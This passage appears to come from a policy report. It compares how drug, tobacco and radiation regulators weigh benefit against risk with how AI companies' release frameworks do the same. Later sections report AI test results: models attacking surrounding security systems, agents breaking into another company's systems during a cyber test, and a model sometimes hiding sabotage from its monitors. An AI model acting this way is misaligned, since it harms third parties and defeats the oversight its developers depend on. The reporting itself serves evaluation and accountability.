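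Both clozapine and troglitazone depended on blood tests that many patients skipped, but only clozapine stayed on the market. Its patients had no equivalent drug. Pharmacies had at times withheld clozapine from people without a test, whereas troglitazone's liver tests were only recommended. Clozapine's danger also often developed slowly enough for a test to help. When FDA researchers looked at patients whose blood counts had become moderately or severely low, all those with earlier tests had shown a downward trend, some over a week or two and others over months.

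### Opioid programmes that nobody could evaluate

For opioids, the FDA could not even establish whether the REMS reduced harm. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, had raised the general problem in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013). In 2020 it published a review of two opioid programmes, one covering long-acting painkillers such as OxyContin and the other covering fast-acting fentanyl for cancer patients already used to opioids. Both programmes relied mainly on educating prescribers.

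The programme for long-acting opioids was meant to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths from inappropriate prescribing and misuse. Manufacturers repeatedly missed their targets for training doctors, and their reports contained such poor data that, from 2014 to 2017, the FDA could not tell whether serious harm had fallen. The FDA had little information from before the programme, and it could not separate the programme's effects from those of other measures against opioid misuse, such as the reformulation of OxyContin. During the programme, some manufacturers also marketed opioids deceptively, which undermined the warnings in the training.

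Heyward, Olson and colleagues reviewed the same programme in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to the television station KVIA, they also concluded that the FDA still could not assess whether the programme had achieved its intended outcomes more than five years after it began. According to Citeline's *Opioid REMS*, the agency's own analysis found little evidence in surveillance data that the programme had changed safety outcomes, but did not show that it had been ineffective.

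In 2018 the FDA changed the programme's goals from outcomes such as overdoses to the amount of voluntary training that prescribers completed. Training is easier to count, but high completion shows only that the manufacturers delivered the safeguard, which is a weaker claim than harm reduction and much weaker than net benefit. To measure the training's effects, the FDA would have needed to record overdoses and prescribing before the training began, and to start it earlier in some places than in others so that it had a comparison group.

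### Sparing men treatment after prostate screening

A safeguard can also come after the intervention it makes safer. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) finds many cancers that would never have caused trouble. The test itself does little harm, but surgery or radiotherapy for such a cancer can leave a man impotent or incontinent without benefiting him. In active surveillance, doctors instead monitor a low-risk cancer with repeated tests and biopsies and treat it only if it seems to progress.

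The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care, gave PSA screening a D in 2012, recommending against it for men of any age. It judged that screening 1,000 men prevented at most one death from prostate cancer over about ten years, and noted that around 90% of American men whose cancers were found this way had early treatment. In 2018 it raised the grade to C for men aged 55 to 69, which means that the net benefit is small and each man should decide with his doctor.

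By then, trials had run for longer, which made the Task Force more certain that screening prevents some deaths and stops some cancers from spreading. It now estimated that screening 1,000 men prevents about 1.3 deaths and 3 cases of metastatic cancer over roughly 13 years. Active surveillance had also become more common. In one group of American practices, its use among men with low-risk cancers rose from about 10% in 2005–2009 to about 40% in 2010–2013.

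The Task Force did not say how much of the change it owed to surveillance, but there are reasons to think surveillance alone would not have been enough. Men aged 70 and over could also choose surveillance, yet the grade for screening them stayed at D because they are less likely to live long enough to benefit from screening and more likely to suffer its harms. The Task Force also still expected many complications. Of 1,000 men offered screening, about 100 would learn that they had cancer, and about 80 would eventually have surgery or radiotherapy, some of them after surveillance. About 50 would become impotent and 15 incontinent.

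Surveillance has its own risk. In a British trial that published ten-year results in 2016, about 1% of men died of prostate cancer whether doctors monitored them, operated or gave radiotherapy. But the cancer spread more often in the monitored group, and over half the men in that group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy.

### Weighing what remains in a medical device

Makers of medical devices follow an international standard, ISO 14971, in which benefit is considered later than it is for drugs. The manufacturer first describes the device's intended use and writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk and reduces any that exceed the criteria, following the same ranking of measures as ISO/IEC Guide 51, with safe design first. It must also check that each control works and does not create new risks.

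Next, the manufacturer compares the remaining risk with the criteria. If the risk is still too high and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. If they do not, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use. Finally, the manufacturer weighs the combined remaining risk from all the hazards against the benefits.

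Suppose the symptom chatbot counted as a medical device and its maker had set a limit of 120 missed emergencies per million uses, but the filtered version missed 150. The maker would have to look for a better design, then for a protective measure such as a nurse's review. If neither could feasibly bring the figure within the limit, the maker could still argue that the emergencies the chatbot catches outweigh those it misses.

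A positive case would not allow that, because the risk would still exceed the limit. The more flexible rule makes sense for an implant that gives a dying patient the best chance of survival, because the patient both bears the risk and receives the benefit. The rule is harder to defend when the harm falls on strangers, or when the manufacturer set the limit itself and can exceed it by arguing for an exception.

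European law on medical devices is stricter about benefit. Manufacturers must weigh risks against benefits even when each risk meets their criteria. They must also reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Under that rule, the chatbot's maker could not tighten its filter so far that the chatbot answered every question with only the clinic's phone number.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

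The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because the question is narrow. Reviewers judge one substance, at a stated dose, for a stated condition and group of patients. The question is almost as narrow for the symptom chatbot, because it has an intended use, its users have a recognisable problem, and researchers could test it in a trial.

A general-purpose AI model has no single indication, dose or patient group. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about chest pain, and a few use it to plan fraud. Its developer could not fill in the first row of the FDA's table, because there is no single condition to enter. The second row would need a different baseline for each use, such as a colleague, a search engine or nothing. An average over these uses depends on how common each one is, which can change within months.

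A developer could instead judge the main uses separately and restrict those that do net harm, much as the FDA restricted which patients could take alosetron. Suppose a model's medical use is worth +30, programming use +5 and criminal use −20, for a total of +15. Blocking only the criminal use would raise the total to +35. A filter that stops 80% of the criminal use but also 10% of the other uses would raise it to +27.5.

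The calculation assumes that the developer can tell the uses apart. A doctor can diagnose severe bowel disease or test for antibodies to a virus, and the patient has little reason to lie. A developer often sees only what a user types, and criminals can lie about their purpose. Drug regulators have a milder form of this problem, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved for. The inspector general worried about this with fentanyl, whose revised programme no longer said that only patients with severe flare-ups of cancer pain should get it. But patients have to go through a prescriber and a pharmacist to get fentanyl, whereas most people reach an AI model directly.

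The harms also fall on different people. A patient on clozapine can weigh the risk of a blood disorder against relief from hallucinations, but the victim of a cyberattack gets nothing from the attacker's use of a model and never agreed to the risk. In this respect a general-purpose model is more like an opioid than clozapine, and opioids are the drugs for which the FDA found it hardest to show that a safeguard worked.

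Past data also predict a drug's future effects better than an AI model's. Clozapine is the same molecule as in 1989, and one patient's neutropenia does not make another's more likely, so a rate from thousands of veterans helps predict the rate in the next thousand. AI developers replace their models within months, and one fault can affect every user at once. Attackers also look for gaps in a safeguard, whereas missing a blood test does not make a patient more likely to develop neutropenia.

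These differences rule out a single FDA-style verdict on a general-purpose model, but the lesson of troglitazone still applies. A developer who says that a release does more good than harm provided its safeguards work needs evidence of how often those safeguards operate in ordinary use. For troglitazone, that evidence was in insurance records, but researchers published it only after the drug had left the market.

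## How do tobacco and radiation law separate reduced harm from net benefit?

American drug law combines a medicine's benefits and harms in a single judgement. American tobacco law and European radiation law split that judgement into parts. A tobacco company that wants to advertise a product as safer must prove that the product harms each user less and, separately, that it makes the population healthier. A British company with a new use for radioactive material needs a government decision that the use is worthwhile, however low the dose.

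### Claims of reduced risk and reduced exposure

Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009. Under Section 911 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company needs an FDA order before it can advertise a tobacco product as less harmful than others.

A reduced-risk order lets a tobacco company say that its product lowers the risk of disease. To get the order, the company must show that the product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users. It must also show that the product will benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. The first requirement concerns reduced harm, and the second concerns net benefit, but only to health. The actual-use condition rules out evidence like the machine readings that made light cigarettes look safer than they were.

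A reduced-exposure order permits a weaker claim, that the product exposes users to less of a harmful substance. According to an FDA briefing for its advisers (FDA, 2025), the company must show that the reduction in exposure is substantial and that later studies are "reasonably likely" to find a measurable and substantial fall in illness or death. This helps companies whose products are too new to have data on disease. Although the test accepts weaker evidence about individual users, the company must still address net benefit by showing that the order is expected to benefit the population's health.

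For the symptom chatbot, fewer wrong answers would correspond to reduced exposure, and fewer missed emergencies to reduced risk.

The FDA issued its first reduced-risk orders in October 2019, for eight kinds of General Snus, a moist Swedish tobacco that users hold under the lip. The orders allow the maker, Swedish Match, to say that using it instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases, including lung cancer and heart disease. Swedes had used snus for decades, so researchers could compare disease rates in snus users and smokers. FDLI's *Highlights and Insights from the General Snus Modified Risk Tobacco Product Decision* (2020) concluded that the process works for a company with "extensive evidence on an established product" and the patience to complete it.

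IQOS, a device from Philip Morris that heats tobacco without burning it, had no such history. In 2020 the FDA refused to let the company claim a lower risk of disease but allowed it to say that switching completely from cigarettes reduces the body's exposure to harmful chemicals. CSP Daily News' *FDA files Philip Morris MRTP renewal applications* reports that further orders followed in 2022.

FDA (2024) announced the renewal of the snus orders in November 2024, with the same claim. It was the first renewal of any such order and runs until November 2032, according to NACS's *FDA Renews Authorization for Eight General Snus Products* (2024). In April 2026, six years after the first IQOS order, the FDA renewed the IQOS orders for five years, again under the reduced-exposure provision, so Philip Morris may still advertise only lower exposure.

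Opponents argued that the companies had not shown how the claims affected people's behaviour. UCSF's *FDA should not renew modified risk granted order* notes that the first snus orders required follow-up studies. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2024) objected that the company's study of snus use did not show whether the advertised claim had changed people's perceptions or habits, particularly those of smokers. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2025) also opposed the IQOS renewal, arguing that most users would not get the promised reduction given how they use the device. Smokers who use IQOS but still smoke cigarettes every day, for example, have not switched completely.

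The campaign routinely opposes tobacco companies, but its point about snus is strong. There is good evidence that snus is less dangerous than smoking. The advertisement's benefit depends on smokers reading it and switching to snus, and five years of sales under the order should have been long enough to find out whether they did.

### The test for selling a new product

Permission to advertise a product as safer is separate from permission to sell it. Any tobacco product that was not on the American market by 15 February 2007 needs authorisation, and the FDA must refuse unless the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to weigh the risks and benefits to the whole population, including the chance that current tobacco users will stop and that non-users will start.

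For e-cigarettes, the benefit comes mainly from smokers who switch, and much of the harm comes from teenagers who take up nicotine. The calculation excludes money and enjoyment. According to *What Is “Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health”?* (2020), a legal analysis, the test covers only the health of the population. The FDA need not consider economic costs or illegal trade, and it is not required to prioritize young people over adult smokers.

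Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fruit-flavoured vape gets 1,000 smokers to switch, each gaining 5 healthy years, and 4,000 teenagers to start, each losing 1.5. The gain is 5,000 years and the loss is 6,000, so the vape does net harm. An age lock that kept out half the teenagers would cut the loss to 3,000 years and leave a net gain of 2,000.

Now suppose that a tobacco-flavoured vape, which teenagers ignore, would have got 900 of the same smokers to switch. The fruit flavour then adds only 100 switchers, who gain 500 healthy years. Even with the lock, it leads to the loss of 3,000 healthy years, so selling it does net harm compared with selling the tobacco flavour alone. The lock would have to keep out more than eleven in twelve of the teenagers for the fruit flavour to be worth adding.

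The FDA's policy on flavours has largely followed the second comparison. In a 2024 survey, 88% of young people who vaped had used a flavoured product, and fruit was the most popular flavour. The agency therefore asked makers of sweet-flavoured products to prove that these helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did.

Cigarette brands already on sale in February 2007 did not need authorisation, so the most harmful products on the market were exempt from a test that a much less harmful new product can fail.

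### *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*

More than 500 companies applied to the FDA to sell over 6.5 million e-cigarette products. Two of them, Triton and Vapetasia, made nicotine liquids with names such as Blueberry Parfait and Killer Kustard Blueberry. Both submitted a review of the scientific literature, and Vapetasia added a one-off survey of adults who vaped or used to. The FDA rejected their applications in 2021, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

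According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the FDA wanted evidence that each sweet flavour benefited adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured product did. It expected a randomised trial or a study that followed the same people over time, but said it would accept other evidence that was robust enough. A survey taken at one moment is weak evidence because people who like fruit flavours may differ in other ways from people who like tobacco flavour, and the survey cannot show who would have switched anyway.

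Both companies had also submitted plans to keep their products away from minors through age checks, quantity limits and shop inspections. The FDA had told applicants that such plans were critical, but then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate them. It conceded that strong restrictions could in theory outweigh the appeal of sweet flavours, but said that no plan it had seen did so. In effect, the agency had set *e* close to zero for a whole class of mitigations. It had some reason to, because teenagers had been getting vapes despite sales restrictions, but a company with an unusually good plan had no way to prove that it worked.

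A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled that the FDA had misled applicants about what it would require. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside, holding that the FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its earlier guidance on scientific evidence, device types and comparisons between flavours. Justice Alito wrote in the Court's opinion that the agency was "feeling its way toward a final stance", a description that Justice Sotomayor rejected in a separate opinion.

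The FDA did not dispute before the Supreme Court that it had erred by ignoring the marketing plans. It argued that the error made no difference because it had read almost identical plans from other companies and refused them too. The Court said the Fifth Circuit had used too strict a test for harmless errors and sent the question back to that court. It also declined to decide whether the agency should have consulted the public before adopting its standard for flavours. The ruling concerned fair procedure, and the justices did not decide whether flavoured vapes do more good than harm.

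In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the flavour standard worked as a binding rule, which the FDA could adopt only after giving notice and inviting public comments. The court cancelled the FDA's refusals of several manufacturers' products. Earlier that year, it had rejected a different challenge to the standard, calling the standard "a balancing test, not a ban", as the FDA Law Blog reports.

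The law firm Keller and Heckman represented the manufacturers, but acknowledges in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026) that the ruling authorises no products and leaves the FDA free to compare flavours. The agency could adopt the same standard again after a consultation.

### An age lock in place of extra benefit

A mitigation did change the outcome in May 2026, when FDA (2026) authorised two menthol pods, one mango pod and one blueberry pod for the Glas G2 vape. Mango and blueberry were the first flavours other than tobacco and menthol that the agency had allowed in a vape. To unlock the device, a buyer has to prove with government identification that they are at least 21 and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working if it is away from the phone for long, and the app makes random biometric checks that the registered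 owner is using it.

The FDA's *Director’s Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026) explains the reasoning. Glas had run a three-month randomised study in which smokers used pods of different flavours. The fruit and menthol pods did not produce significantly more switching than the tobacco pod, so Glas could not show the extra benefit that the FDA had demanded of Triton. The FDA decided that Glas did not need to show this, because it expected the lock to reduce the risk to young people enough.

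Glas still had to show a net benefit. Between 12% and 18% of the smokers in its study switched completely, depending on the flavour. The FDA compared this with published studies in which fewer than 6% of smokers quit with little or no help. It also estimated that the pods carry between 1.4% and 10% of the lifetime cancer risk of cigarettes. According to the memo, a maker has to demonstrate less benefit when its product's known risks are lower.

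That principle is sound, but the evidence for applying it here is thin. None of the 43 people under 21 who tried to activate the device succeeded, but with a group that small, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as nearly 7%. The study also tested only whether young people could unlock a vape themselves, not whether someone older would unlock one for them. The FDA recognised that the lock might work less well in everyday use, so it restricted advertising and required the company to report on how well its measures work.

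The comparison with unaided quitting also has problems. Glas recruited smokers who were open to trying vapes and followed them for three months, while the published studies followed different people for 6 to 12 months.

A more basic difficulty is that the result depends on the baseline. The fruit pods look beneficial compared with continued smoking, but they have no demonstrated extra benefit over selling only the Glas tobacco pod, which the FDA also authorised, so any teenager who gets past the lock is a net loss. In the invented example, the lock would then have to be 100% effective to break even, up from eleven twelfths. The FDA could plausibly reply that some smokers who would never try a tobacco-flavoured vape would buy a mango one, but a study that assigns flavours at random cannot show what people would have chosen in a shop.

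ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) contrasts the FDA's decision on Glas with earlier ones on menthol vapes from Juul and NJOY, which had shown that menthol helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. The FDA's memo on Juul ran to more than 90 pages, while its memo on Glas has six and omits the number of smokers in the study. Ten Democratic senators called the Glas authorisation "shortsighted and reckless".

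In August 2026, the FDA authorised a second vape with an age lock, JUUL2, but only with tobacco and menthol pods. Owners can choose whether to use the lock (Clearing the Air, *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology*, 2026). After six weeks, 28% to 49% of those using the menthol pod had stopped smoking, compared with 20% to 35% of those using the tobacco pod. The FDA relied on that benefit to adults when it judged that the menthol pod was worth the risk to young people.

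### Delay

The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide whether a company may sell a new tobacco product. Glas applied in 2021, was refused, and got its authorisation five years later. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a huge backlog and routinely missed deadlines. Applications to advertise lower exposure can also be slow. Philip Morris applied for the IQOS renewal in July 2023, according to the FDA's *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)*, and waited almost three years.

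Delay harms health if the product would have helped people stop smoking. It also weakens the test itself, because pressure grows to let products be sold without a decision. In May 2026 the FDA published guidelines that allow more unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches to be sold, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Senior officials in the agency's own tobacco centre had not known the guidelines were coming. Paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued, arguing that the policy lets companies skip the review that the law requires, as Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports. In September the FDA (2026) said that it was considering changes to its application rules in light of its experience and recent court cases.

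### Justification, optimisation and dose limits

The International Commission on Radiological Protection is an independent body whose advice forms the basis of radiation law in most countries. Its 2007 recommendations rest on three principles. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses, the number of people exposed and the chance of exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), given economic and social factors. Dose limits cap the total that one person may receive from regulated sources. The recommended limits are 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 millisievert a year for the public. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

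In radiation law, justification requires a practice to have a positive net value, while optimisation concerns only whether one more layer of shielding would remove enough harm to be worth its cost. Dose limits exist because a practice can do net good while a few workers receive most of the dose. The limits do not apply to patients, who also benefit from the scans they have, but a doctor must justify each scan for the individual patient.

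Lightning conductors show why a low dose is not enough to justify using a radioactive source. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers sold conductors with a small radioactive source near the tip, which was meant to charge the surrounding air and draw lightning from further away. People in the building below received almost no radiation, far less than the public limit. But there was no convincing evidence that these conductors worked better than a plain metal rod. Without a demonstrated benefit, neither the tiny dose nor the later work of disposing of the sources was justified. France banned new radioactive conductors from 1987.

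Some smoke detectors also contain a radioactive source and give people a similarly tiny dose. Many countries have accepted them because early warning of a fire saves lives. But France has been phasing them out of workplaces and public buildings, even though their dose has not changed, because improved optical detectors can do the same job without radiation.

### Justification as a separate decision

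The European Union's 2013 Euratom directive on radiation requires governments to ensure that each new class of practice is justified before anyone adopts it. They must consider reviewing an existing class when important new evidence appears about its effectiveness, consequences or alternatives. The directive also bans the deliberate addition of radioactive substances to food, cosmetics, toys and jewellery, at any dose.

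Britain has kept the same system since leaving Euratom. Under regulations made in 2004, a government minister decides whether the economic, social or other benefits of a new class of practice outweigh the damage it may do to health. Other bodies then decide whether a particular design or site is safe. In 2010 the energy secretary ruled that two types of nuclear reactor, the EPR and the AP1000, were justified. The safety and environmental regulators did not accept the EPR's design until 2012 and the AP1000's until 2017. Neither decision was enough on its own to allow a reactor to be built.

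Critics say justification can become a formality. The minister who ruled on the reactors belonged to a government that wanted new nuclear power stations. The decision covered a whole class of reactor, years before anyone knew what a particular plant would cost. Practices in use in Britain before May 2000 needed no new decision, much as cigarettes sold before 2007 were exempt from the American test for new tobacco products.

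A fuel plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, is probably the clearest example. British Nuclear Fuels had already spent about £470 million building it to turn recovered plutonium into reactor fuel when ministers ruled, in October 2001, that its operation was justified. They left the construction cost out of their assessment because the money was already spent. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth challenged this in court and lost.

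The ministers' arithmetic was correct for the choice they faced, since refusing permission would not have recovered the money already spent. But a company that builds before getting permission can make almost any project look worthwhile. The forecast of benefits was also badly wrong. The designers intended the plant to make up to 120 tonnes of fuel a year, but it made much less than that in total over almost ten years, and it closed in 2011.

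### American changes to optimisation

The dispute in the United States is about ALARA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to reconsider ALARA and the assumption behind it, that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at low doses. The order asked the commission to consider fixed limits instead and gave it 18 months to finish rewriting its rules. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed his department to remove ALARA from its own rules, which apply to the national laboratories.

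Opponents of ALARA argue that it has no clear stopping point. Companies keep spending to reduce doses that are already below natural background, where researchers have struggled to detect any harm. Its defenders reply that the harm may be real but hard to measure. In 2021 the commission rejected petitions to abandon the assumption of proportional risk. A 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, including at low doses.

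If doses below some level do no harm, reducing them further wastes money. If they do a little harm, the word "reasonably" already allows a company to stop when the next reduction costs too much, so the complaint is about how inspectors and companies apply it. Either way, removing optimisation affects how much protection a worker gets below the limit, which in the United States is 50 millisieverts a year. American law has no general counterpart to the British decision on justification, although environmental reviews of new reactors compare benefits with costs. Without optimisation, an American operator whose doses are within the limit has met an acceptable-risk test, and radiation rules don't require any further test of whether the exposure was worthwhile.

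## What do AI companies' frameworks and AI laws ask developers to show?

No official in AI regulation decides whether a new use of AI is worthwhile, as a British minister does for new uses of radiation. AI companies write most of their own release standards, and governments mostly ask them to publish and follow those standards. Nearly all of these company and government documents require a claim that the risks are acceptable, or something weaker. The main exceptions are Anthropic's policy and a 2024 memo to American federal agencies, which both call for a judgment about whether the benefits justify the risks.

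### OpenAI's test and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research itself. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if the model creates a new kind of danger, for example because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

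OpenAI's safeguards for a High or Critical model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the model is released. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with safeguards, report how well those safeguards work and assess the risk that remains. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

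This is an acceptable-risk test. Staff set a target for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that the phrase fits any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how much protection a particular level needs. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to compare it with a numerical limit, but without a limit, outsiders have nothing to check OpenAI's conclusion against.

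OpenAI first applied the test to a Critical model in the summer of 2026. AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Separately, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

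The framework was not ready for such a model. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026 it said it needed to go beyond the framework and would revise it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical, described the safeguards such a model needs, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release. That announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assessed models as High or Critical.

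OpenAI slowed down, at some disadvantage to itself, and specified safeguards before the release. But it worked out what a Critical model needed while a finished one was waiting for approval, so it lost the main advantage of setting a limit in advance.

Most of the published evidence compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This drop supports a claim of reduced harm only if a successful request to Astra is no more dangerous than one to Sol, and OpenAI had just rated Astra as much more dangerous. If each success enabled five times as much harm, the total would be about the same. The refusal rate leaves out the classifiers that also screen requests, so the full system should do better.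 But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes a newer model look better by comparison.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to hide sabotage from the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

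The announcement contains no estimate of Astra's benefits. OpenAI hoped the model would help defenders find and repair flaws, but at first it let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities. It also warned that safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. In the notation of the net-value formula, OpenAI acknowledged *b* and *c* but left out *B*, which its framework did not require.

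### Google DeepMind's acceptability decisions

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe danger without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments now include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026, version 3.1 added tracked capability levels in some areas.

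An explicit decision is better than an implicit one because someone has to take responsibility for it. But it still covers only risk. A company whose model passed would have made the first half of a positive case, and would not have to attempt the second half, showing benefit.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks from its models. In it, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after mitigations for each kind of catastrophe. Anthropic must also include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. This is a net-benefit claim, which no other company framework discussed here requires.

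The first determination appeared in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It takes up two sentences near the end of about 100 pages. The company concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because these activities keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

In a separate part of the report, about four pages long, Anthropic argues that a company with some of the world's best models can promote especially beneficial uses, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and speak to governments with more authority. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for testing models, and its support for California's AI safety law.

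Anthropic sensibly counts only the benefits it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, which excludes services that a competitor would have provided anyway. But it does not estimate the size of those benefits or compare them with an estimate of the harm.

Anthropic argues that the benefits need not be large because the risks are low. This is a legitimate form of threshold analysis if "low" refers to expected harm. The report rated the four risks in words, from "very low" for automated research to "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Somebody could reasonably call either a one in a million or a one in a thousand chance of disaster "very low", but if the disaster would kill 10 million people, the first amounts to 10 expected deaths and the second to 10,000. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage when choosing which threats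 to study, so it could publish a range.

Another difficulty is that the benefits come from the company's position rather than from any particular model. A discount for nonprofits doesn't show whether releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the report, did more good than continuing to sell its predecessor. The same argument would apply to almost any release that kept Anthropic competitive. It can support the claim that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, but deciding whether to release a model requires comparing its release with delaying or restricting it.

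Anthropic also concedes in the report that it may be speeding up AI development elsewhere, since competitors can copy its models and its commercial success attracts investment. It says it isn't obvious whether faster development is good or bad overall, and calls the effect a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". That description seems too mild, because the effect could easily be larger than all the listed benefits combined, and if nobody knows whether it is positive or negative, the sign of the total is also unknown.

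Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is longer and more detailed about risk. Thezvi recounts that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" because it had become less certain of its evidence. The Next Web reported that the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers had also led it to raise one of its February ratings. The August report again has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company and, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), again concludes that the company passes a societal cost-benefit test.

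In February, Anthropic said that it might have to rely more on its case about benefits if risks rose, and by its own ratings they have risen. One of the models in the August report, Model 2, is for internal use only, so its benefits have to come through what Anthropic does with it.

Anthropic describes more concrete benefits in the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The foreword says that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Figures like these could inform a risk-benefit determination if someone worked out what would have happened without Claude and compared the difference with the risks.

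### Can a company judge its own net benefit?

A company that profits from releasing a model has a reason to overestimate the model's benefits and underestimate its risks. Anthropic's argument is especially open to this bias because the company's own success is supposed to produce the benefit, so a decision that is good for business will usually look good for the world too. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. Employees may sincerely share the belief that the world needs them at the frontier, since people who doubted it would be less likely to work there.

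The same problem affects judgements about risk. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. METR explained that the models had already reached the top of the scale on most available tests.

One of the two main safeguards against bias in Anthropic's policy is published reasoning. The company shares a full version of each report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one with all regular staff. It also publishes a version and must disclose every redaction. Without publication, no one could criticise the two-sentence determination. Although initially sceptical, thezvi credits the reports with revealing a good deal that Anthropic had no duty to disclose.

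The second safeguard is outside review, which the policy requires only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide information a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access, including to data that Anthropic had not published. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it publicly disagreed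 with Anthropic in finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Both reviews dealt with risk. Under the policy, a full reviewer considers whether the report has enough information to assess the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they dispute its key claims and how the company could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could challenge the benefits as a key claim, but no one has to examine them. Reviews can also come late, because reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board and then have 30 days to comment. By then, the models may have been in use for months.

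Drug companies are no more impartial about their products than Anthropic is about its models, and the FDA relies heavily on trials that drug companies pay for. But the FDA's reviewers can demand more data and refuse approval, while Anthropic's reviewers can only publish their disagreement.

### The tradition behind safety cases

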